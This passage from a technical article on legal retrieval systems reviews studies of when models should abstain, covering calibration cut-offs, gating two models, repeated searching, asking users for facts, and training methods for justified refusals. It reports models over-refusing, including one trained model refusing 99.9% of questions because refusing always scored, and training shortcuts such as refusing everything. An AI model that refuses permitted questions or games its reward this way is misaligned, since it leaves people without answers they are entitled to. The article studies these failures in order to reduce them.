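Real probabilities can also be too high. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the average confidence of decision models exceeded their accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12, and most of the models made 10% to 30% of their errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. If a model is 0.08 too confident near the cut-off, a firm that sets the cut-off at 0.91 will accept answers with as little as an 83% chance of being right. A cut-off of 0.91 is right for a firm that considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a needless review, whereas 0.83 is right if a wrong answer is only five times as bad. The gap between confidence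 and accuracy depended much more on the dataset than on the model, so a vendor's calibration figures are a poor substitute for a test on the firm's own questions.

Generative models can state their confidence in words, but it may not match their accuracy. In a pilot on 1,000 CaseHOLD questions, Demir found an average gap of 0.29 between GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Abstaining whenever the stated confidence fell below 0.90 still removed many wrong picks. Stated confidence can therefore help to rank answers, but a team needs labelled questions to find the right cut-off.

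Stating the threshold in the prompt and letting the model decide when to abstain works badly, at least with small open models. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The wording of the prompt therefore affected abstention much more than the threshold did. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct, so that the model only had to compare two numbers.

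Larger models do better but still perform poorly. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a system that never answers.

The program should apply the cut-off itself, after recalibrating the probabilities on labelled questions of the same kind. In Moon's tests, an external cut-off of 0.5 worked well when the labels came from the same questions. When the labels came from one trivia set and the test questions from another, an external cut-off of 0.75 did worse than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain.

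### Ten models and a missing holding

Demir's CaseHOLD experiment removed the correct holding from 1,670 of 5,314 questions and compared four decision models with the six generative ones. It replaced each removed holding with the most similarly worded correct holding from another test question, up to a limit. On average, the substitutes resembled the removed holdings about as closely as CaseHOLD's own wrong options did (0.28 against 0.30 on a word-overlap measure), so the altered questions were not unusually deceptive.

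The last two columns of the table follow from Demir's error rates, counting every picked holding as an answer.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 60% | 70% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 75% | 73% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 56.5% | 1.8% | 85% | 70% |
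| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 81% | 57% |
| *Generative models* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78% | 76% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 83% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 88% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 92% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 94% | 48% |

Jev's caution helps less than its lead in the first column suggests. Jev and pplx-decider have the same selective accuracy, although Jev declines far more often. Across all questions, including those where the right holding was present, Jev cited a wrong holding in about 18.1% and Gemini in 18.7%. Jev sent 18% of all questions to needless review, against 3% for Gemini. On these figures, Jev alone would be the better choice only if a wrong citation did more harm than about 25 needless reviews.

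The decision models do have two advantages, price and an adjustable cut-off. On the original questions, where the right holding is always present, pplx-decider scored 88.1% and Gemini 88.2%, but pplx-decider cost about a fifty-fifth as much. A firm can also move the decision models' cut-off on the probability of "none of these", whereas a generative model that returns only a letter has a single operating point. When matched to the false-flag rate of each of the five generative models other than Gemini, both pplx-decider and d1-ultra recognised more of the missing holdings than that model did. Gemini remained ahead, recognising 62.2% of missing holdings at a false-flag rate of 4.2%, compared with 57.7% for pplx-decider at the same rate.

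### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also tried three ways of pairing a decision model with a generative one. With a veto, the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" is above a cut-off. With an agreement gate, it accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and otherwise sends the question to a person. With "System One first", the decision model answers when its top probability is high enough, and the system calls the generative model only for the rest, which mainly saves money. Demir chose the cut-offs using a random 30% of the questions and measured the results on the other 3,720.

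All six generative models got the *In re Bernal* question wrong, but three of the four decision models chose "none of these". Using any of those three as a gate would have sent the question to a person, whichever generative model it was paired with.

Over the 3,720 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation in 18.4% and caused a needless review in 3.0%. Gated by pplx-decider, it gave wrong citations in 9.4% and caused needless reviews in 12.7%. Per 100 questions, the costs are:

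| | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with the gate | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

The gate is worth using when $9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0$, which simplifies to $9.0k > 9.7$, or $k > 1.08$. A firm that believes a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review, as few lawyers would dispute, can therefore justify the gate without a precise estimate of $k$. The second model adds less than 2% to the bill.

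If anything, 1.08 is too high, because Demir counts a review as needless whenever the right holding was among the options, even if Gemini had picked a wrong one and the review caught the mistake. However, the share of correct outcomes includes correct refusals. It barely changes (78.5% to 78.0%) because fewer right holdings reach the lawyer directly but more of the missing ones get a flag. The break-even point would also shift if authority were missing from more or less than 31% of the questions, the rate in this test.

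The gate cannot catch an error that both models make. Both chose the same wrong holding on 9.4% of questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 5%, since pplx-decider alone is wrong on about a quarter. Two models trained on similar text are probably misled by the same similarities in wording.

Cheaper pairs also work. GLM 5.3 Flash gated by pplx-decider, for example, gave wrong citations in 12.8% of questions, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of the price. With $k=1$, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination, but with $k=5$ a combination was best for every pair. With $k=10$, the best policy for most pairs cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of the questions to a person. A firm in that position would benefit more from a better model or better search than from a better cut-off.

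### A copy that runs on the firm's own computer

Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service, so they cannot use a hosted model like Jev. Demir therefore trained Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough for a workstation, to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions. The training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card and used no correct answers. Demir trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the correct answers instead.

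| Model | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. The first copy behaves almost exactly like Jev, including its mistakes, but its probabilities are more accurate than Jev's. The second is clearly better overall, and its probability of "none" separates missing from present holdings about as well as pplx-decider's does (AUROC 0.889 against 0.887). A firm should train on correct answers where they exist, as they do for published opinions that state the holding. Copying another model makes sense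 for questions nobody has labelled. Demir trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

### Where a confident decision model goes wrong

CaseHOLD supplies a list of possible answers. Research questions seldom come with one, but a program can turn part of the work into a closed question, such as whether passage 3 supports "21 days". The order of the options can change the result. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested Jev on the same difficult exam questions with the options in different orders, and more than half of its initially correct answers did not stay correct. Shuffling the options and repeating the question is an easy way to test whether a legal answer is stable.

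The generative models ran at the lowest reasoning setting above none, and each cost less than a dollar per thousand questions. Stronger models, or the same ones with more reasoning, might decline more accurately. Demir also used only one prompt for each kind of model and tested only on United States case law in English.

The wording of the abstention option seems to matter a lot. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), Jev chose "None of the above" for 53.9% of the questions where it was correct, but "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 10.5%. Yang and colleagues let Jev hand a question to a stronger model when unsure. Jev did so on 1.6% of 738 practical decisions and for only 3 of its 40 errors. When a cut-off on Jev's probability was used to hand off the same number of questions, the remaining answers were more accurate. An option that describes the text, such as "none of these passages states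 the deadline", will probably work better than one that requires the model to report its own uncertainty.

A decision model's probability can mislead when the context contains nothing relevant to the answer. Demir cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink in which Jev's confidence could stay high on such inputs. This weakness could not show up on CaseHOLD, because its passages always contained a relevant excerpt. In a legal RAG system, a high probability therefore does not prove that the search found anything useful.

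Outdated text causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues gave Jev a dated log of people joining and leaving projects, followed by a one-line summary that omitted a person's latest change. Although the log contradicted the summary, Jev chose the outdated state in 61% to 100% of cases when it was among the options, depending on the log's length and number of changes. Jev's confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well when the mistakes were its own (AUROC 0.83), but barely better than chance when they came from the summary (0.53).

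A repealed statute, or an old practice note that summarises it, could mislead a legal question-answering system in the same way. Training helped little, as models that learned to use the hand-off option handed off only 3% to 9% of these inherited errors. Reasoning helped much more. When asked directly whether a summary was correct, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of the outdated ones if it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 70% for Jev on logs of the same length. A model that reasons should therefore check dates, versions and amendments, and the decision model can then handle narrow questions about text that passes.

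### Searching again

Once the program has withheld an answer, it can search again, ask the user for a fact, give part of the answer or pass the question to a lawyer. A second search is the natural first step when the flag is for missing law, because it is quick and inexpensive. But more searching makes models more likely to answer questions that have no answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, contained a false premise or left out necessary information. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models did worst on questions that left out necessary information, declining only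 22% of them with search. One such question was "What is the capital of Georgia?", where searching cannot establish whether the user means the country or the American state.

When o4-mini could search up to 19 times, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search, and accuracy levelled off after about seven. The model also kept getting worse at declining to answer, and the cost kept rising. Two or three searches are a sensible starting limit for a legal system. Each search should look for the source named in the flag, such as "Building Act decree, Article 119", instead of rephrasing the tenant's question. After each search, the sufficiency rater should read the new passages afresh and apply the same standard.

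How often a model declines an unanswerable question depends heavily on the kind of text the search returns. Xie and colleagues found that six models declined 16% to 20% of the time when the search returned only documents that seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when it returned only documents indicating that there was none. Documents of the latter kind are rare, since people mostly write down what is known. A legal publisher could add some, such as a note that a state has no statute on deposit interest. When the researchers added ten artificial documents per question, the share of correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps partly because the search seldom ranked those documents highly.

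Prompts that mentioned abstention, gave examples of it or had the model first judge whether the question was answerable raised correct refusals from 50.2% to between 60% and 63%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points. None of the questions was legal, and several of the models are now old, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to legal questions or newer models.

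### Asking the user

When an answer depends on a fact the user hasn't given, the system should ask for it. Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, gives the example of a worker who asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right clause and answers that employees qualify after two years of continuous service. The worker has been there for fourteen months. The passage is correct and the answer matches it, but the system never asked how long the worker had been employed.

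In Baidya's scheme, the system asks the user for missing information that the user could supply, such as length of service, and otherwise abstains. A legal question-answering system should also search before it abstains, but a search can't find a contract clause that the parties never wrote.

This choice is difficult for models. Baidya tested three RAG pipelines without special training on 900 questions, split equally among cases that called for answering, asking and abstaining. The data included government rules and confidentiality agreements. The pipelines chose correctly 34%, 34% and 38% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Better search alone left the accuracy of the choice unchanged and raised the rate of hallucinated answers from 42.7% to 51.7%, which fits the pattern Xie and colleagues found.

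A version trained on examples to choose between answering, abstaining and asking did better on other test questions, but it was still weakest at asking. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken choices, was 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and only 32.6% for asking. It chose correctly on 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of those in longer conversations, partly because a length limit cut off the earlier turns. All these systems used a model with 7 billion parameters, and larger models should do better.

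The best of the untrained pipelines also had a rule that a legal developer shouldn't copy. It asked the user for clarification whenever the retrieved passages differed too much in meaning, taking this as a sign of conflict. The old and new versions of the tenancy statute, which set 14 and 21 days, are worded almost identically, so the rule would miss their conflict. The two Korean decrees on floor area cover different things, so the rule might ask the petitioner a needless question about passages that complement each other.

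The system should ask about one fact at a time and keep a list of the others. In one of Baidya's examples, the question "Am I eligible for the pension plan?" omits the type of employment and the years of service, and the model asks only about the first. The program then has to ask about the second before it answers. It should also carry forward the facts but not the earlier answers, because Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini declined less often after a series of answerable questions.

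### Partial answers and the lawyer's queue

Some users don't know the missing fact or won't give it. If the passages cover every possibility, the system can still give a conditional answer: "Employees qualify after two years of continuous service, so the answer depends on when you started." A worker with fourteen months of service can tell from this that they don't qualify yet. If the passages don't cover every possibility, the question should go to a lawyer.

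A lawyer should also get the questions on which two models disagree, those still missing relevant law after the last permitted search, and those where a mistake could make the client lose a right. The file should contain the question, the facts, the passages, the searches already tried and the item still missing. Including the withheld draft may save time, but a lawyer who reads "30 days" first may look for support for that answer rather than for the rule, so the draft probably belongs at the end.

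The queue can become long. In Demir's test, Gemini alone declined about 22% of the questions and, judging by the figures, the agreement gate raised this to between 34% and 41%. If the lawyers can review only 20%, the cut-off depends on their time instead of $k$. The firm can then withhold the least certain fifth of the answers, but it should know that it is releasing answers that the cost rule would have withheld.

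Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool, not its vendor, should choose the operating point. A tenant using a free service can't make that choice and may have no lawyer to turn to when the tool withholds an answer. Whoever runs the service therefore has to choose for the tenant, and should at least name the missing source and a legal aid office that could help.

Each question a lawyer resolves provides a label for recalibrating the cut-off. But those labels cover only withheld answers, so a lawyer also needs to check a random sample of the released answers.

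## Training models to decline when support is missing

A firm can also use its lawyers' labels to train the answering model to decline when the passages don't support an answer. In fine-tuning, developers show the model example inputs with the correct output for each, which is a refusal if the context is insufficient. In preference training, they show it two responses to the same input and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

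With each method, the model can find a shortcut that works on the training examples but does not involve reading the passages.

| Method | Data it needs | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Questions and passages, each with a target answer or refusal | Refuse only when the passages are off-topic |
| Preference training | Two responses to each question, with the better one marked | Favour short responses, or any refusal |
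| Reinforcement learning | Questions with known answers, sufficiency labels and a program that scores responses | Refuse everything, because refusing is easy |

Training for other goals can also affect refusals. *AbstentionBench*, which covers twenty datasets, found that fine-tuning for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining (cited in Demir).

### Fine-tuning on refusals

The easiest way to make an example of insufficient context is to pair a question with random passages. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained on such examples can tell sufficient from insufficient context by topic alone. The model might learn to refuse the tenant's question when the passages are about fishing licences, but still answer it when they are about deposits and don't give the deadline.

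Zhao and colleagues instead ran several search methods on each question. In half of the results they made sure the supporting passage was present, and in the other half they replaced it with another passage. The number of passages stayed the same, and the unhelpful ones ranged from closely to barely related.

Another shortcut comes from labelling questions by what the model remembers. In R-tuning, developers find the questions that a model gets wrong without passages and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. Zhou and colleagues compared R-tuning with versions of fine-tuning that include passages in the examples. The table shows how often Qwen-2.5-7B refused simple factual questions after each kind of training.

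| Training | Refused with ten irrelevant passages | Refused with one relevant and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| Irrelevant passages only, refusing if the model does not know the answer | 42.3% | 23.0% |
| Relevant passages only, always answering | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-tuning makes models refuse too often. They count a refusal as excessive if the model could have answered from memory. With ten irrelevant passages, R-tuning raised the rate of excessive refusals from 35.5% to 67.8%. Training with irrelevant passages lowered it to 27.0%.

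A legal refusal flag needs a different standard. Ten irrelevant passages support no answer, so the model should always decline, even if it remembers one. By that standard R-tuning did best, missing flags on 28.3% of questions, compared with 63.7% before training. Its drawback appears in the last column, which is the closest figure to a false-flag rate. The R-tuned model sometimes refused because it did not remember the answer, even though a passage contained it. Zhou and colleagues' measure of how well the model used a relevant passage also fell, from 0.738 to 0.682.

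Fine-tuning a model on legal examples does not guarantee that it will rely more on the law it is given. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) describes training six models on 2,165 examples in two languages, each pairing a question with the section of Bangladeshi law needed to answer it. The training changed how the models answered but did not detectably increase their reliance on the supplied law. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it on the same questions with and without the governing passage.

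### Training on pairs of responses

The usual method for preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO). A language model assigns a probability to any response, and DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(r^+)}{\pi_0(r^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^-)}{\pi_0(r^-)}\right]\right),$$

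where $r^+$ is the better response, $r^-$ the worse one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ its starting version. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting version.

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) describe Trust-Align, a method that uses DPO with 19,000 pairs of responses. To find realistic mistakes, they ran a small model on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents and collected about 41,000 faulty responses. In 13,067 of these the model answered without support, and in 8,786 it refused although the documents held an answer. The other errors were inaccurate answers and bad citations. They kept roughly the worst half and paired each response with a better one.

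Training on these pairs penalises both missed and false flags. On one test set, where 64% of the questions could be answered from the documents, the trained Llama 3 8B answered 56%. When Song and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model answered every question in the test set.

The balance may not hold on other questions. Zhao and colleagues applied Trust-Align to Qwen3-4B and tested it on HotpotQA. The model declined 96.6% of the questions whose supporting passages were missing, but it answered only 11.5% of the others correctly. Trust-Align teaches long answers with citations, so HotpotQA's short answers may have put the model at a disadvantage, but format alone probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

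DPO may also be unnecessary if a firm only wants a better refusal flag. Song and colleagues report that DPO beat plain fine-tuning in 26 of 27 comparisons on their overall score, but in only 17 of 27 on the part of the score that measures refusals. Most of its advantage came from better citations.

### Building legal pairs

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* applies preference training to law by training reward models, which score other models' responses. A developer could use these scores to choose among several drafts or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

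LegalRewardBench is a benchmark built from Legal RAG Bench, which has 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage. LegalRewardBench gives each question six contexts of ten passages. Only three of the six contexts include the supporting passage. The other passages come from random sampling, keyword search or search by meaning.

The researchers excluded the supporting passage's whole "topic family", meaning every passage whose section number starts with the same two parts, because a neighbouring passage might also contain the answer. If section 5.7.3 holds the answer, for example, section 5.7.11 is excluded too.

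This makes the "unanswerable" label more reliable, although a passage in another family could still repeat the rule. It also leaves out some of the most realistic failures, such as the tenant's search, which found the right statute but not the deadline.

Four open models, with 14 billion to 744 billion parameters, answered every question in every context, producing 2,400 responses. In a wider test of unanswerable contexts, they correctly declined 95% of the time with random passages but only about 74% of the time with passages from keyword or semantic search. They also made many false flags, and did not attempt an answer about 19% of the time even when the supporting passage was the only text they received.

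A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each response in up to four steps:

1. Did the response attempt an answer, abstain, or come out unusable?
2. If it attempted an answer, do the passages support it?
3. Does it reach the same conclusion as the expert's reference answer?
4. Does it include the essential rule, condition or exception?

For an answerable context, the first step on which two responses differ determines which is better. For an unanswerable context, only the first step counts, and abstaining is better than answering. The four responses to each context make six pairs, so the 600 contexts gave 3,600 pairs. The researchers dropped the ties, which left 1,220.

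| Why one response is better | Pairs |
|---|---|
| It answers, and the other wrongly declines | 610 |
| It declines, and the other answers without support | 347 |
| The passages support it better | 169 |
| It reaches the right conclusion | 56 |
| It is more complete | 38 |

### Why short refusals score too well

A language model can score a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Suppose a refusal has 9 tokens averaging −0.8 each, and a supported answer has 60 tokens averaging −0.4. The refusal scores higher, at −7.2 against −24, even though the answer's tokens are more probable on average. If the score is the average per token, the answer scores higher, at −0.4 against −0.8.

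The difference in length is even larger in LegalRewardBench, where refusals average about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them average about 94 to 104. A model that compares totals will therefore tend to favour refusing, whatever the passages contain.

The researchers used the average for their legal tests. They also had Ministral-8B rewrite the short response in uneven pairs, so that the model could not learn to judge by length:

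- If a short refusal was the better response, Ministral wrote a refusal of two or three sentences that explained what was missing.
- If a short refusal was the worse response, Ministral wrote a confident answer from general legal knowledge, ignoring the passages.
- If the worse response was a bare "No", Ministral wrote a longer answer that was still incomplete.

The second rewrite removes the length difference, but it also replaces the false flag with an unsupported answer to compare against the supported one. False flags accounted for half of the original pairs, so the rewritten legal data contains little or nothing to discourage a model from declining too often. A model could get the 347 pairs with unanswerable contexts right by always favouring the refusal, without reading the passages.

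### What the legal reward model learned

The table shows how often Ministral-8B gave the better response a higher score after DPO on different data. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, which covers similar errors outside law.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs, original lengths | 61.9% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs, balanced lengths | 81.8% |
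| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs barely helped, and the general ones helped more. Balancing the lengths produced most of the gain. However, Ministral rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Ministral's rewriting.

The general benchmark gives better evidence that the model did not simply learn to favour refusals, because its pairs still include false flags. After training on both sets, Ministral preferred the answer in 93.0% of pairs with enough context (up from 74.4%) and the refusal in 78.0% of pairs without it (up from 30.0%). Each figure is based on at most about 50 pairs.

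The legal test is also smaller than its 280 pairs suggest. The 84.9% combines 124 pairs from the development set with 156 from the test set. The researchers split the data by question, so the 156 test pairs come from only about ten questions. On those pairs alone, accuracy was 56.4% before training, 58.3% after plain fine-tuning and 91.7% after DPO. The test favors DPO because DPO directly increases the difference in probability that the test measures.

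The researchers also tested Ministral on US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, training raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, Ministral almost always chose "Yes", so it got 100% of the "Yes" questions right and 0.3% of the "No" questions. Afterwards it got 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions right. This is a real improvement in reading statutes, but the test does not show whether the model can recognise missing law, because every question came with the statute that answered it. The gains were much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B (2.6 points) and Qwen3.5-27B (2.2 points). On 117 bar exam questions, Ministral gained 4.3 points.

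No lawyer checked the judge model's labels. When three other judge models labelled the responses, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed, so the labels do not depend much on which judge applied them. But judge models can share mistakes about law. The experiments also tested only how the models scored responses, not the responses they wrote. It is still unknown whether this training would make a legal system decline more accurately.

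### Rewarding a justified refusal

In reinforcement learning, the scores for right answers, wrong answers and refusals determine how cautious the model becomes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of scores. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first gave −1 for a refusal and the second gave 0. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval on four sets of general questions.

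| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Refusal scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Refusal scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model stopped refusing when training penalized a refusal as much as a wrong answer. With no penalty for refusing, it gave far fewer wrong answers and still got more right than before training.

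The second set of scores is equivalent to the earlier cost rule with $k=1$, and a firm could in principle match a higher $k$ by penalizing mistakes more. But the scores still reward a correct answer from memory, so training on them does not teach the model to depend on the passages.

Giving refusals a positive score can teach a model to refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia over several steps. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.05. The model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, presumably because early in training it seldom completed a search successfully, while a refusal always scored points. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of good searches and then trained it with a refusal score of 0.2, it refused 23.9% of questions.

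The effect of changing the mix of training questions was no easier to control. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused 52.2% of test questions if it started without the search examples, but only 1.8% if it started with them.

The solution is to base the refusal score on how often the model gets each question right before this training. If that share is $p$, the basic score is $1-p^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma=0.2$ in the best version. A further adjustment depends on how often the model refuses overall. The share of answered questions that the model got right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

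This scoring suits general questions better than legal ones, because it depends on the question and not on what a particular search finds. If the model usually gets the tenant's question right ($p=0.9$), the basic score for refusing is only about 0.02. When a search misses the deadline, the model still scores better on average by guessing if its guess has more than about a 2% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method may encourage refusals on subjects on which models perform poorly, which in law could mean small jurisdictions.

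### Rewarding the reason for a refusal

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for identifying what is missing as well as for refusing. In one example, a mathematics problem asks for $x^2+y$ but never defines $y$. The model should reply "I don't know" and then point out that $y$ is missing.

A 3-billion-parameter model was first fine-tuned on 4,600 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, where about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Refusing an unanswerable question earned a reward of 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a separate checking model accepted the explanation. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1.

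| Version | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Prompt with five examples | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| More fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |

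Abstain-R1 refused far more of the unanswerable questions, with only a small rise in false refusals. That result depended on the penalty, because without it the model wrongly refused more than a third of the answerable questions. The prompt with examples achieved much of the improvement without training, so it is the natural first step for a team with a small model.

The model both refused and correctly explained what was missing on 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. The initial fine-tuning mattered most for this result. Without it, the model still refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing on only 8.5%.

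None of this work tested legal questions or retrieval. The method is closest to the "missing facts" label. A false flag rate near 20% would still be too high for most legal services, although larger models should start from a better baseline.

### Rewarding the judgement about the passages

GRACE's training comes closest to what a legal flag requires. A response earns 0.5 points for following the required format and 1 more for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. If the passages are sufficient, the response can earn further points for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. If they are not, the model may still give an answer marked as coming from memory, but it earns no points for that answer.

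Zhao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers.

| Model and test | Flagged insufficient context, before | After | Right with sufficient context, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 42.2% | 74.9% | 78.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 60.8% | 66.2% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | 30.7% | 74.5% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
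| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 89.2% | 44.6% | 27.4% | 88.9% |

In three of the four cases, the model flagged more insufficient contexts after training, with little or no drawback. In the fourth, Llama refused too often before training and missed more than half of the insufficient contexts afterward. The same rewards can therefore make a model refuse more on one kind of question and less on another.

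### A training set for legal questions

These results suggest building legal training data by pairing each question with several contexts that differ as little as possible, though nobody has tested this method as a whole. For the Korean fire-safety question, one context would contain both decrees, and another would replace the definition of "floor area" with a different provision from the same decree. Topic and length would then be almost useless for predicting whether the model should decline.

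Some sufficient contexts should also contain unhelpful passages. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) recommends this because a refusal earns its reward directly, while an answer earns one only if the model accepts the passages and answers correctly. Without difficult examples that it should answer, a model can start to refuse whenever the context is messy.

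Refusals should vary in length and wording, and each should name the missing source or fact. In preference training, a refusal should be the worse response about as often as it is the better one.

The labels should record whether the passages support an answer, not whether they state the law completely. If the training data marked the general rule in the German blood-sample case as insufficient, the model could learn only to rely on its memory or to distrust rules that look complete.

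## Testing whether the flag is right

A team that builds such training pairs should keep some questions out of training and use their pairs to test the flag. The test measures how often the system flags insufficient contexts and how often it flags sufficient ones. Both rates depend heavily on how the team makes the insufficient contexts.

### Building the pairs

For each test question, the team should do the following:

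1. Have a lawyer find every passage the answer needs. These passages and a few unhelpful ones form the sufficient context.
2. Copy that context, remove one needed passage and put a near miss of similar length in its place. For the tenant's deposit deadline, this could be the section on where a landlord must keep the deposit.
3. Confirm that the original context supports an answer and the altered one does not.
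4. Run the system on both contexts with the same prompt.
5. Add contexts from searches that failed in real use, and label them by reading them.

Both contexts in a pair go with the same question, so if nothing else changes, any change in the system's behaviour comes from the passages. In the German exam benchmark by Zubaer and colleagues, the instructions change as well as the context. The prompt with retrieved statutes omits three lines that appear in the prompt without them and adds a block on how to read statutes.

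If a question needs several passages, the team can make several altered contexts, each missing a different rule or definition. If the team removes an exception that no other passage mentions, the remaining context still counts as sufficient under the labelling rules proposed earlier, so comparing the original and altered contexts tests the search, not the flag. If a question has several parts, the team should grade each part separately, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* does, because a system may have to decline one part and answer another.

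Confirming that the text lacks an answer takes the most work. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) reports a human check of questions that automatic methods had written to be unanswerable. For one method, 44% of the checked questions had an answer in the text. In a test that includes such questions, a system that answers them correctly appears to miss flags.

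*MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, used a search to find documents similar to the source and a model to help reject those likely to contain the answer. A person then checked the rest, and a program searched them for the answer's wording. The program alone would not be enough for law, because a search for "21 days" misses "three weeks".

The team should also record which questions it had to drop. Setiawan could plant a convincing false answer for only 40% of the questions in one set and 66% in another. With good passages, the models scored 22.6 and 10.7 points higher on the questions that were kept than on the dropped ones. A test set limited to questions that are simple to edit may therefore be easier than the firm's real work.

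### Why random passages make the test too easy

The easiest way to replace a missing passage is with a random one, but a model can then decline just because the topic is wrong. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports that models correctly declined 95% of the time with random passages, but only about 74% of the time when they couldn't rely on topic alone. A weak search method can make the test almost as easy as random passages do. GloVe, an older word-based method, returned passages so far off topic that the models declined 90% of the time.

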